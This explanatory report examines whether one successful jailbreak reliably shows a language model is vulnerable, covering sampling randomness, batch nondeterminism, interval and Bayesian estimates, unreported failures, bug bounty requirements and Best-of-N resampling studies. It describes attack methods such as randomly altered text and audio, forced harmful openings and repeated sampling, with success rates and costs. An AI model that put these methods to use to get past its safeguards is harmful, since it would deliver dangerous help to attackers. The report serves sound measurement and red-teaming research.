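# Whether one successful jailbreak is reliable evidence that a model is vulnerable

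## What is a jailbreak attempt, and why can the same attempt end differently?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its safeguards should make it refuse. Developers train chat models to turn down certain requests, such as for help building a phishing website, and testers look for wordings, formats or recordings that get the help anyway. Companies test this way before releasing a model, and academics do it to compare models and defences. The evidence they publish is usually a single transcript or a percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Both depend on chance, because a language model normally draws its answer at random and the same input can get a refusal on one try and a full answer on another.

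### One attempt, step by step

A test starts from a request, which is one harmful task from a test set, in its original written form. The tester turns the request into an input by leaving it unchanged, adding text around it or having someone read it aloud. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the procedure formally. The model receives the input under a configuration, which includes a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), settings that control random choice, and a length limit. The model returns a response, and a judge, which may be a person, a keyword rule or a second model, marks it as a success or a failure for the attacker. An attempt consists of one input and the one response to it.

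The same visible prompt can reach the model as different inputs, because many products add stored memories or retrieved documents to what the user typed, and these can change between attempts. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, lists this along with changes of model version and differences in serving hardware. The largest and most deliberate source of chance is the random choice of words in the response. The judge can also label identical responses differently. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Haiku to label the answers of small open models. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same response five times, byte for byte, on 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so on only 1 of 643 such prompts.

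### From scores to words

A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a piece of software called the decoder picks one token, and that token joins the text from which the model computes the next set of scores. If *u* stands for a token's score and *T* for the temperature, the formula is

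$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Suppose a model has just processed a harmful request, and the first token of its reply will be "Sorry" with probability 0.9 or "Sure" with probability 0.1. (Real models spread some probability over thousands of other tokens.) The decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "Sorry" if the number is below 0.9 and "Sure" otherwise, so the same model can begin its reply to the same input in either way.

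Temperature controls how random this choice is. The figures of 0.9 and 0.1 hold at a temperature of 1, where the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of "Sorry". Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of the odds, which makes them 3 to 1, so "Sure" comes up a quarter of the time. Lowering it to 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, and "Sure" falls to about 1.2%. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so decoders switch to greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, in this example "Sorry".

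Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p as a remedy for incoherent text. With either setting, the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. With top-p at 0.95, both "Sorry" and "Sure" remain possible. With top-p at 0.8, "Sorry" reaches the threshold alone, so "Sure" can't occur however many times the tester tries. At least in a toy case like this, a setting that many write-ups leave out can make a one-in-ten event impossible.

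Decoders make random draws using a pseudo-random number generator, which produces a random-looking stream of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed gives the same stream. Hydari and Iqbal describe a model's output as a sample from a distribution until someone fixes the seed, the weights, the input and the numerical environment, after which it's an ordinary function of its inputs. Fixing the seed selects one draw without changing the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so a hundred runs with one seed are close to a single observation copied a hundred times. Commercial services offer weaker guarantees. Google Cloud offers only a "best effort" to repeat a response under a fixed seed, according to its *Content generation parameters*, and its service picks a random seed by default.

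### Why the first words matter so much

Each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next, so a reply that begins "Sorry, I" tends to continue as a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions. The base version of the model, which had no safety training, answered harmfully in 68.6% of cases. When they forced its replies to start with a stock refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Conversely, when they forced safety-trained models to start with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful output rose from almost zero to more than 50% as the forced opening grew longer.

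Random sampling can produce the same kind of opening by accident, and Qi and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why repeated sampling alone had broken some models. But the models they studied are now old, and they also showed that a model trained to return to a refusal after a bad start resisted these attacks better.

Newer models often write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, which should give them a chance to recover from a bad start. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that they seldom do. In tests on four open models, a simple classifier was trained to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. It scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the text of that token instead did little better than guessing.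 The internal signal rose sharply near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

They also cut reasoning traces off after the first 20% and sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace. The eight answers nearly always had the same outcome. Their measure of disagreement stayed under 0.2, whereas coin flips would have given 0.875.

This suggests that, unlike in the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, the input often determines the outcome in these models before any random draw, and that where chance does affect the outcome, it mostly does so early. Some requests would then fail on almost every attempt and others would succeed on almost every attempt, while for the rest, one attempt would be weak evidence of how the next will end. The classifier's balanced accuracy peaked at about 88%, though, so this middle group may not be small.

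### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, identical inputs often give different responses. Larsen ran each of 876 harmful prompts five times at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B returned the same text all five times for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

In floating-point arithmetic, computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. Every addition rounds, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A token's score depends on an enormous number of such sums, so a different order can shift it slightly. This usually does no harm, but it can change which token the model picks when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025)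 reports a greedy run in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. When the same model was given the same question on a differently configured system, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two responses diverged from there.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the many parallel threads on a graphics chip, which may finish in any order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that this explanation misses the main cause, since the same calculation on the same chip gives exactly the same result a thousand times running. The post instead attributes the change to batch size. A server groups many users' inputs into a batch and processes them together, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The size depends on how busy the server is, which no user can see or control.

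To test this, Thinking Machines sent one harmless prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with one token and 8 with another. When the test was repeated with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, though generation was slower. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues fit this account well enough, because their outputs varied when they changed the batch size and the type and number of chips, and most of that variation disappeared when they stored numbers at a higher precision.

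A model's reply can change in wording without changing the verdict. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for refusals that flipped when only the batch changed. On three small models, automated scoring found changed labels in 0.51% of safety tests. He then reviewed 63 candidate cases by hand and judged 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowers the rate to about 0.16%. The rest were mostly reworded refusals that the scorer had misread. When he reran 55 candidates on one machine, 22 flipped again with the standard routines and none did with the batch-independent ones. Only one person reviewed the cases and the models were tiny by current standards, so the exact rate shouldn't carry much weight. Still, batching seems to be a real but minor cause of changed verdicts, and ordinary sampling a much larger one.

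### When the input is speech

An audio model is a language model that accepts speech or other sound as input and answers in text, speech or both. Older voice assistants first transcribed the speech and passed only the text to the language model, but an audio model takes in the sound more directly. It receives the recording as a series of numbers, often 16,000 per second, and a component called an encoder condenses short slices of that series into vectors, which the model also uses to represent text tokens. The model then computes scores and the decoder draws tokens as before. Voice, speed and background noise all change the vectors, so two recordings of the same request are different inputs. Resampling means drawing a new response to an identical input, such as the same audio file, whereas making a new recording also changes the input.

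### Success probability and success rates

The per-attempt success probability, *p*, is the chance that one attempt on a given request succeeds under fixed conditions. It depends on the request, the model and the configuration, and it can't be observed directly. In the example, *p* needn't equal 0.1, the chance that a reply opens with "Sure", because such a reply may still turn into a refusal. If six in ten replies that opened with "Sure" gave real help, and no reply that opened with "Sorry" did, *p* would be 0.06.

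ASR@1 is the success rate with one attempt per request, and it estimates the average of *p* over the test set. ASR@K is the share of requests on which at least one of *K* attempts succeeds. Two models with the same ASR@1 can have very different ASR@K. Suppose *p* = 0.1 on every request for one model, while for another, attempts always succeed on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. Both have an expected ASR@1 of 10%, but with ten independent attempts per request, the first model's expected ASR@10 is about 65% and the second's is still 10%. An ASR is therefore ambiguous unless it is reported with the number of attempts per request.

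### Three claims that rest on one success

People cite a single success as evidence for three different claims. The weakest is that the model can fail, meaning that *p* is above zero for this request under these conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of testing an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it isn't meant to measure anything. The claim still depends on the judge having correctly counted the attempt as a success.

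Another claim is that jailbreak attempts often succeed against the model. This concerns the size of *p*, or its average over many requests, and it depends on how many attempts failed as well as on the one that worked. A single transcript of a successful attempt doesn't show how many others failed.

The claim that the model fails more than another model requires the most evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues use the statistical term estimand for the quantity that a measured rate is meant to estimate. If one treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than another's three-year rate, that doesn't show the first treatment is better, however many patients took part, because the two rates estimate different quantities. Comparing one model's ASR@50 with another's ASR@1 has the same defect. A sound comparison needs the same requests, the same number of attempts and comparable settings for both models,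 and a judge that makes the same kinds of error at the same rate on both models' responses.

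## What does one successful jailbreak prove?

If the judge was right to count it as a success, one harmful answer is enough to show that *p*, the probability of success, was above zero for that request under those conditions. But *p* could still have had almost any value above zero, because a jailbreak that works one time in a thousand can produce the same transcript as one that works every time.

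### What one attempt rules out

Statisticians usually express this kind of uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, and a standard choice for small numbers of attempts is the "exact" interval of Clopper and Pearson. Its lower end is the value of *p* that would give a 2.5% chance of at least as many successes as were observed, and its upper end is the value that would give a 2.5% chance of at most that many.

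The chance of a success in one attempt is *p*, which equals 2.5% when *p* is 0.025, so the lower end of the interval after one success is 2.5%. The upper end is 100% because "at most one success in one attempt" is certain for every value of *p*, so the method can't exclude any high values. The chance of a refusal is 1 − *p*, which falls to 2.5% when *p* reaches 0.975, so the interval after one refusal runs from 0 to 97.5%.

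Any value of *p* between 2.5% and 97.5% is therefore consistent with either outcome. A tester who only wants a lower limit can put the whole 5% of allowed error on that side and claim with 95% confidence, after one success, that *p* is at least 5%. One attempt can't support a much stronger claim without further assumptions.

### How likely is a repeat?

Unlike a confidence interval, a Bayesian calculation takes into account what people already know about jailbreaks, for instance that a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests most of the time. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each value of *p* was before the attempt, and gives more weight to the values that made the result more probable. A Beta distribution is the convenient prior for a quantity between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Each success adds 1 to α and each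 failure adds 1 to β.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4 to simulate 159 requests. They chose these values to test their estimation method and didn't fit them to a real model, but the distribution's shape is plausible. More than half of the requests have a *p* below 5%, a few have a high *p*, and the mean is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. After one success, the distribution becomes Beta(1.4, 4), and the mean rises to 1.4/5.4, or about 26%.

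The success nearly triples the expected value of *p*, but the jailbreak will probably fail next time. There is only about an 11% chance that *p* is above one half, and a 20% chance that it's below one tenth.

The figure of 26% is also the chance that a second attempt under the same conditions succeeds. For a request with success probability *p*, two independent attempts both succeed with probability *p*². The average chance of two successes is then E[*p*²], the average chance of a first success is E[*p*], and dividing one by the other gives the chance of a second success after a first:

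$$P(\text{repeat}) = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \frac{(0.4 \times 1.4)/(4.4 \times 5.4)}{0.4/4.4} = \frac{1.4}{5.4} \approx 0.26$$

The same ratio equals E[*p*] + Var(*p*)/E[*p*], so what matters is how much *p* varies between requests. If *p* were 9% on every request, the variance would be zero and a success would teach the tester nothing, leaving the chance of a repeat at 9%. If one request in eleven always succeeded and the other ten never did, the average would again be 9%, but a repeat would be certain. Different priors give very different answers from the same evidence:

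| Prior | Expected *p* before | After one success | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 40): requests much alike | 9.1% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Beta(0.4, 4): the example above | 9.1% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Beta(0.04, 0.4): nearly all or nothing | 9.1% | 72.2% | 2.8% |
| Beta(1, 1): every *p* equally likely | 50.0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The first three priors have the same mean, so even a tester who knew a model's exact ASR@1 couldn't tell from it how likely a particular success is to repeat. When Feng and colleagues fitted Beta distributions to real attacks, α was often below 1 and β below 2. Any prior with such values puts the chance of a repeat above one third, higher than in the example. However, their model treats each attempt as a fresh run of the whole attack, in which the method may generate a new prompt. Their fits therefore describe how often a method succeeds on a request, which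 may differ from how often one fixed prompt does.

### Failures that nobody reports

These calculations assume that the tester made one attempt and would have reported it whatever the outcome. Those assumptions may not hold for a jailbreak that reaches the public. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, points out that many appear on social media. Someone who posts a screenshot there has no obligation to mention earlier failures.

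Suppose that *p* is either 0.5 or 0.05. If the tester made a single attempt, a success is ten times as probable under the first value as under the second, so it favours 0.5 by ten to one. If the tester made *K* attempts and showed only a success, the relevant event is "at least one success in *K*", and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{1-(1-0.5)^K}{1-(1-0.05)^K}$$

This ratio is about 2.5 for ten attempts and 1.006 for a hundred. A hundred attempts would almost certainly have produced a success under either value, so the transcript hardly helps to choose between them. A tester who keeps trying until something works will eventually have a transcript for any *p* above zero.

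Reporting the number of attempts fixes most of the problem. With the Beta(0.4, 4) prior, a success on attempt *n*, after *n* − 1 failures, gives an expected *p* of 1.4/(4.4 + *n*). A success on the first attempt gives 26%, as before. A success on the eleventh gives 9%, the same as the prior, and a success on the twentieth gives about 6%. A successful jailbreak can therefore be evidence that the model is safer than the tester had thought, if it took enough attempts.

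The same distortion can arise without anyone hiding anything. If a prompt works one time in a thousand and a thousand people each try it once, there's a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. Anyone who succeeds can truthfully post that it worked on the first try, while the others have nothing interesting to post.

Testers may also change the wording between attempts. The version that finally works may be a better prompt than the earlier ones, or it may be an equally poor prompt that succeeded by chance. A tester who keeps only the successful prompt can't tell which without running it again.

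A complete log prevents this kind of selection. In August 2024, 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference competed for cash rewards by looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the event's software recorded every prompt and output, so participants couldn't mislead the reviewers by submitting only the model's failures. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match the logged data. Such checks are harder with ordinary reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 such channels and found that most collect the model's name but have no standard field for details such as its version or whether the reporter used the website or the programming interface. Without those details, a second tester may be unable to recreate the conditions of the original success.

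### Why one refusal is weak evidence of safety

A single refusal favours *p* = 0.05 over *p* = 0.5 by 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9 to one, while a single success favours *p* = 0.5 by ten to one. With the Beta(0.4, 4) prior, a refusal lowers the expected *p* only from 9.1% to 7.4%, because a refusal was already the likely outcome. No number of refusals can prove that *p* is zero, although a long run of them puts a low upper bound on it.

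A model that refuses a request once may comply when the same request is repeated. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one attempt per request, none of their three scoring methods found a success. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, at a temperature of 0.8, the default of the software they used. The strictest method in this test, a Qwen3 model with detailed scoring instructions, counted half of the requests as successfully attacked, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. The 50% figure is a poor guide to current models, because Llama 2 is a small model from 2023, nobody had validated the Qwen3 judge for this task, and some of the answers were incoherent. Even so, the increase from none to roughly half is too big to ignore, given that the requests were the same.

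Developers face the same problem after a repair. Suppose a company receives a report of a jailbreak, changes its safeguards, runs the reported prompt once and gets a refusal. In the Beta example, that rerun would have ended in a refusal 74% of the time even if the company had changed nothing. A repair that stops the reported prompt may also leave similar prompts working. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested variants of two known attack families and found that even the best single variant failed on some requests where others succeeded. A defender who blocks only the reported variant could leave the model vulnerable to other variants on those requests.

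### The security view: attackers can try again

Security researchers have good reason to take one success seriously, because an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak to work every time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 63% in a hundred independent attempts and more than 99.99% in a thousand. Feng and colleagues argue that attackers can automate thousands of parallel attempts until one succeeds, so tests that try each request only once understate the risk. On this view, it hardly matters whether a jailbreak works 5% or 50% of the time, since the attacker gets the answer either way.

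The argument depends on two assumptions that don't always hold. One is that failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker. A company that watches for repeated harmful requests could block the account long before the thousandth attempt. The rules of OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) took this kind of defence into account by requiring a winning prompt to get its answers without triggering moderation.

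The argument also assumes that one harmful answer is enough. This may be true of a short piece of dangerous information, but it's less plausible for a long project. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters that guard a model against jailbreaks, includes an illustrative calculation in which an attacker needs help with several steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. With five steps and independent chances, the attacker would get all five detailed answers only about 8% of the time. An attacker might still manage with partial answers or find some of the steps elsewhere.

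### Does "existence proof" reconcile the two views?

Researchers who study measurement argue that one success gives no usable rate and can't show that one model is weaker than another, because the second model might have failed just as easily if someone had tried as hard to jailbreak it. Nguyen and colleagues write that a successful example demonstrates a vulnerability but doesn't establish how consistently the attack works or how much effort it takes.

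Chouldechova and colleagues make an exemption for testing as an "existence proof". They hold that some red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) serves to find examples and unforeseen problems. This exemption seems to offer a way to reconcile security researchers with measurement researchers. The two sides don't contradict each other if security researchers claim only that a weakness exists and measurement researchers say only that its size is unknown.

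This works for deciding what to investigate, but it can't support the whole security argument because of how models choose words. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. If the decoder samples from the full vocabulary and no filter checks the result, every possible answer within the length limit has some chance of appearing, including every harmful one. In that setting, *p* is above zero on every request, so a strict existence proof would establish something that the tester could have worked out without running a test. Top-k sampling, top-p sampling or a filter can bring *p* down to exactly zero.

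A real success is worrying because it occurred within a number of attempts that an attacker could realistically make, so the concern depends on the size of *p*. One success in one attempt puts the lower end of the exact interval at 2.5%, while one success in a hundred puts it at 0.025%, with an upper end of 5.4%. The security argument, like a comparison between models, therefore depends on the number of attempts, but it requires a much less precise estimate of *p*.

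The reviewers at DEF CON refused to treat single successes as proof of a flaw. McGregor and colleagues write that one prompt that produces harmful output might point to a systematic problem, but might also reflect "sampling biases". They see such cases as similar to software vulnerabilities, but not as evidence that a probabilistic system has violated its documentation. This frustrated a security engineer who kept submitting them. During the first day, the reviewers introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts alongside $500 for systematic failures. They received so many one-off jailbreaks that by the end of the day they had stopped paying the $50 for jailbreaks. The engineer later demonstrated more general failures and left with $2,350. His early successes seem to have been useful mainly as leads, and McGregor and colleagues recommend that companies keep some limited reward for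 single successes.

### What bug bounties require

Companies that pay outsiders to find flaws have mostly declined to pay for a single successful jailbreak. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that the company excluded jailbreaks from its programme partly because they typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. This objection is about harm, so it would apply even to a jailbreak that worked every time.

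Other programmes require a jailbreak to work on multiple questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that "reliably" gets forbidden answers whatever the question. It tests the technique on a set of harmful biological questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 programme offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get the model to answer ten questions from a clean chat. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as good as the answer a model without safeguards would give.

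Luck is a poor explanation for a jailbreak prompt that works on many questions, but less so if the tester could retry each one. A prompt with *p* = 0.5 on each of ten questions would succeed on all ten in a single pass only about once in a thousand tries. With separate retries, the same prompt needs only two attempts per question on average, so succeeding on all ten is easy.

OpenAI (2026) makes the clearest demand for repetition. Its safety bounty excludes jailbreaks but covers a related attack, in which text planted by an outsider hijacks a user's AI agent. The hijacking must be reproducible at least 50% of the time, but the announcement doesn't set a number of trials. If the attack were tried only once, one that works 30% of the time would have a 30% chance of passing. The two views still disagree about attacks below the threshold. If a thousand agents read the planted text, an attack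 that works 5% of the time would hijack about fifty of them.

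## How often does a jailbreak that worked once work again?

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, took inputs that had each produced a harmful response once and resampled them 100 times. At a temperature of 1, the inputs succeeded again 30% of the time on average for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. These averages are well below the 50% success rate that OpenAI requires before it pays a bounty for hijacking an agent.

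### The Best-of-N experiment

Best-of-N is an automated attack that sends a model randomly altered versions of a harmful request until one succeeds or the attempts run out. In text, it scrambles letters, changes capitalization and alters a few characters. In images, it varies how the written request looks, and in audio it changes the recording's speed, pitch and volume and adds background sound. Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images and audio. GPT-4o judged the responses, and people reviewed the ones it flagged.

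Because the attack stops at its first success, each broken request supplied one input for the resampling test. That makes about 79 text inputs for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 151 for GPT-4o-mini, with the other models in between. Hughes and colleagues found large differences between models:

| Model | Text, temperature 1 | Text, temperature 0 | Images, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
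| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% | 32.1% |

A model's repeat rate is a poor indicator of how easily the attack first broke it. Best-of-N broke 95% of the text requests on GPT-4o-mini and 92% on Claude 3 Opus, but the successful inputs worked again only 26% and 45% of the time, respectively.

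These models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the exact rates are out of date. The 2025 conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* adds o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, to the systems the attack can get past, but o1 is now old too. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes an effort to reproduce 30 published attacks. The researchers checked whether each whole attack reaches its published ASR, not whether one successful input works again. They also fixed the seed or used deterministic settings wherever they could, which removes the variation that resampling measures.

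### Averages that don't agree

Hughes and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how often a successful jailbreak works again. In the introduction, they put the repeat rate at about 20%. In the caption of the table of text results, they give averages of 32% at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 0, but the table's six rows average about 29% and 33%, respectively.

Weighting may explain some of this. Weighting each model by the number of requests that the attack broke on it gives a text average of 30% at temperature 1, which matches the figure in the main text. The 20% might be a rough average over text, images and audio, whose plain mean is 23%. The 47% is harder to explain, because four of the six models have rates below 30% at temperature 0, and the two Claude models would need about 85% of the weight to bring the average up to 47%.

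The error affects the paper's conclusion that jailbreaks are more reliable at temperature 0. The gain is 15 percentage points according to the caption, but about 4 points according to the rows, and 0.1 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### The split at temperature 0

At temperature 0, most text inputs worked either nearly every time or almost never, because greedy decoding seldom changes the outcome between repeats. An average of 33% therefore means that roughly a third of the inputs lead to a harmful response under greedy decoding. The other two thirds succeeded originally because random sampling produced a less likely response.

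The split wasn't perfect, because the companies' servers didn't always return the same text. Newer commercial models also vary at temperature 0. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at that setting. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, responses with different wording can still get the same verdict on whether a jailbreak worked.

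A tester who repeats a jailbreak ten times at temperature 0 and succeeds every time learns little more than from a single run. The same input could still fail most of the time at temperature 1.

### Recordings that sound the same

The 15% figure for audio comes from a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Hughes and colleagues report 100 repeats in the main text but 200 in the appendix that describes the audio test.

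The average also overstates how often a typical recording works again. The median repeat rate was about 2%, so half of the recordings that had once jailbroken the model worked again in at most about 4 of 200 attempts. A minority that worked much more often raised the average.

Hughes and colleagues then made small changes to the successful recordings. The program that altered the speed gave slightly different results each time, so reapplying the same alterations produced a file that sounded identical but differed slightly in more than half of its waveform values. The average repeat rate fell from 14.57% for the exact file to 9.66% for the new one. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" to the request lowered it to 2.45%, and speeding the recording up by 10% before applying the alterations cut it by a factor of ten.

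A second tester can't fairly check an audio jailbreak from a description of the request, speed and noise alone. They need the exact file, and even then, most of these recordings would probably fail on the first try.

### Why a fall is expected

Each of these inputs had been sent once and had succeeded, so its success rate before the resampling was 100% and could not rise. When people select things for an extreme result that was partly luck, a second measurement tends to be less extreme, because the luck doesn't carry over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

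Suppose a tester tries 1,000 different inputs once each, and each has a success probability of *p* = 0.1. About 100 succeed. If the tester runs those 100 again, about 10 succeed. Their success rate falls from 100% to about 10%, even though neither the inputs nor the model has changed.

If *p* differs between inputs, selecting those that worked once also favours inputs with a higher *p*, so their repeat rate falls between the average for all inputs and 100%. This is why one success raised the expected *p* from 9% to 26% in the earlier Beta example. A repeat rate of 30% is therefore not evidence that the company has patched the model since the first test, or that the first result was wrong.

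When a tester resends the same input, each failure lowers that input's expected *p*. Best-of-N sends a new version of the request on each attempt, so the failures are evidence about the request, not about the version that finally worked. If *f*(*p*) describes how the success probability varies between versions of a request, the success probability of the first version that works has a distribution proportional to *p* × *f*(*p*), however many versions failed before it. Its expected repeat rate is E[*p*²]/E[*p*], as in the earlier calculations, but both averages are now taken over the versions of that one request, so the rate depends on how much *p* varies between them.

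### Luck or a better input?

Measuring how much versions differ takes many responses to each. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, collected 300 responses to each of 100 altered versions of up to 400 requests, using open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. He describes the success probability of a version as

$$p = e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}$$

where α is fixed for each request, η is a penalty drawn at random for each version, and *T* is the temperature. No version of a request can succeed more often than $e^{-\alpha}$, and most succeed less often. The penalties follow an exponential distribution with rate β, and a small β means that versions differ widely.

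At a temperature of 1, this model gives an expected repeat rate of $e^{-\alpha}(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)$. Putting in the central values that Biroli fitted for each model gives these figures for a typical request:

| Model | Average version | Version that has succeeded once |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.3% | 6.2% |

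On Gemma, a version of a jailbreak that has worked once is hardly more likely to work on another try than the average version, so its success was nearly all luck. But on Llama, it's more than four times as likely to work as the average version. One successful transcript from each model isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. Biroli mostly altered requests by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the text, and he chose its strength separately for each model. The judge used for these fits was also far too lenient, since human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the jailbreaks it flagged on the smaller Qwen model. The wide gap between Llama and Gemma is probably more informative than any single row.

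The differences between versions seem to be real properties of the inputs. A linear predictor that Biroli trained on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, explained 69% of the variation between versions in held-out data. The differences are much harder to detect from outside the model. Hughes and colleagues used a classifier to predict, from the alteration settings and an encoding of the original audio, which of 1,804 recordings had succeeded. It scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Without access to the model's internals, the practical way to find out whether a success was lucky is to run the input again.

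### Keeping luck out of the score

A tester can avoid regression to the mean by using one set of responses to choose the prompts and another to score them. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, collecting 20 responses from each of 150 small models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each model, they used half of the responses to find the 10% of prompts that broke it most often, then measured how often those prompts broke it in the other half, so the luck that got a prompt selected couldn't raise its score. A tester with a single jailbreak can do the equivalent by counting only the attempts made after the success that led to its discovery.

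Chang and colleagues also tested whether a jailbreak works again after a model has been retrained from the same data with only the random seeds changed. When only the order of the examples in the later stages of training changed, the selected prompts broke the second model 99.4% as often as the first. When the seed of the main training run changed as well, the figure was 93.1%.

Which attack worked best was less stable. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the second in 67% of pairs when only the later training differed, and in 27% when the main training run differed too. These models have only a billion parameters, and the researchers counted any coherent response that wasn't a refusal as a success, so the percentages may not carry over to large commercial systems. If the pattern holds there, a jailbreak that stops working on a new version of a model may have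 stopped by chance, and other prompts that used to fail may now work.

### Why a low repeat rate doesn't make a model safe

An attacker whose jailbreak has worked once already has one harmful answer and can try again for another. An input that works 15% of the time has a 91% chance of working again at least once in 15 more independent attempts. At 2%, the median for the recordings, it takes 114 attempts to reach a 90% chance. Hughes and colleagues estimate that running Best-of-N on GPT-4o with up to 100 attempts per request cost about $9, including the judge, and the attack succeeded on about half of the requests.

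An attacker can also go back to making new versions. Biroli's figures for Gemma suggest this would work about as well as repeating the version that succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues, who got harmful answers from Llama 2 by repeating plain requests, suggest that such safeguards amount to "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". A low repeat rate fits that description, and it mostly hinders people who copy a published jailbreak and give up after a try or two.

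### Counting only inputs that succeed every time

Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter measure that counts an input as a success only if all *k* checks of it come out as harmful. The reported rate is the share of inputs that succeed, which is the usual ASR@1 when *k* = 1. If the checks are independent attempts, the expected rate is the average of *p*ᵏ across inputs, where *p* is an input's chance of success on one attempt. As *k* grows, this average falls toward the share of inputs that never fail.

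They tested four attacks, including Best-of-N, on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They avoided commercial models because they thought systematic jailbreak tests would probably violate the providers' terms of service. As judges, they used two versions of Llama Guard, a model trained to classify harmful text. Going from one check to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge that they compared. For PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

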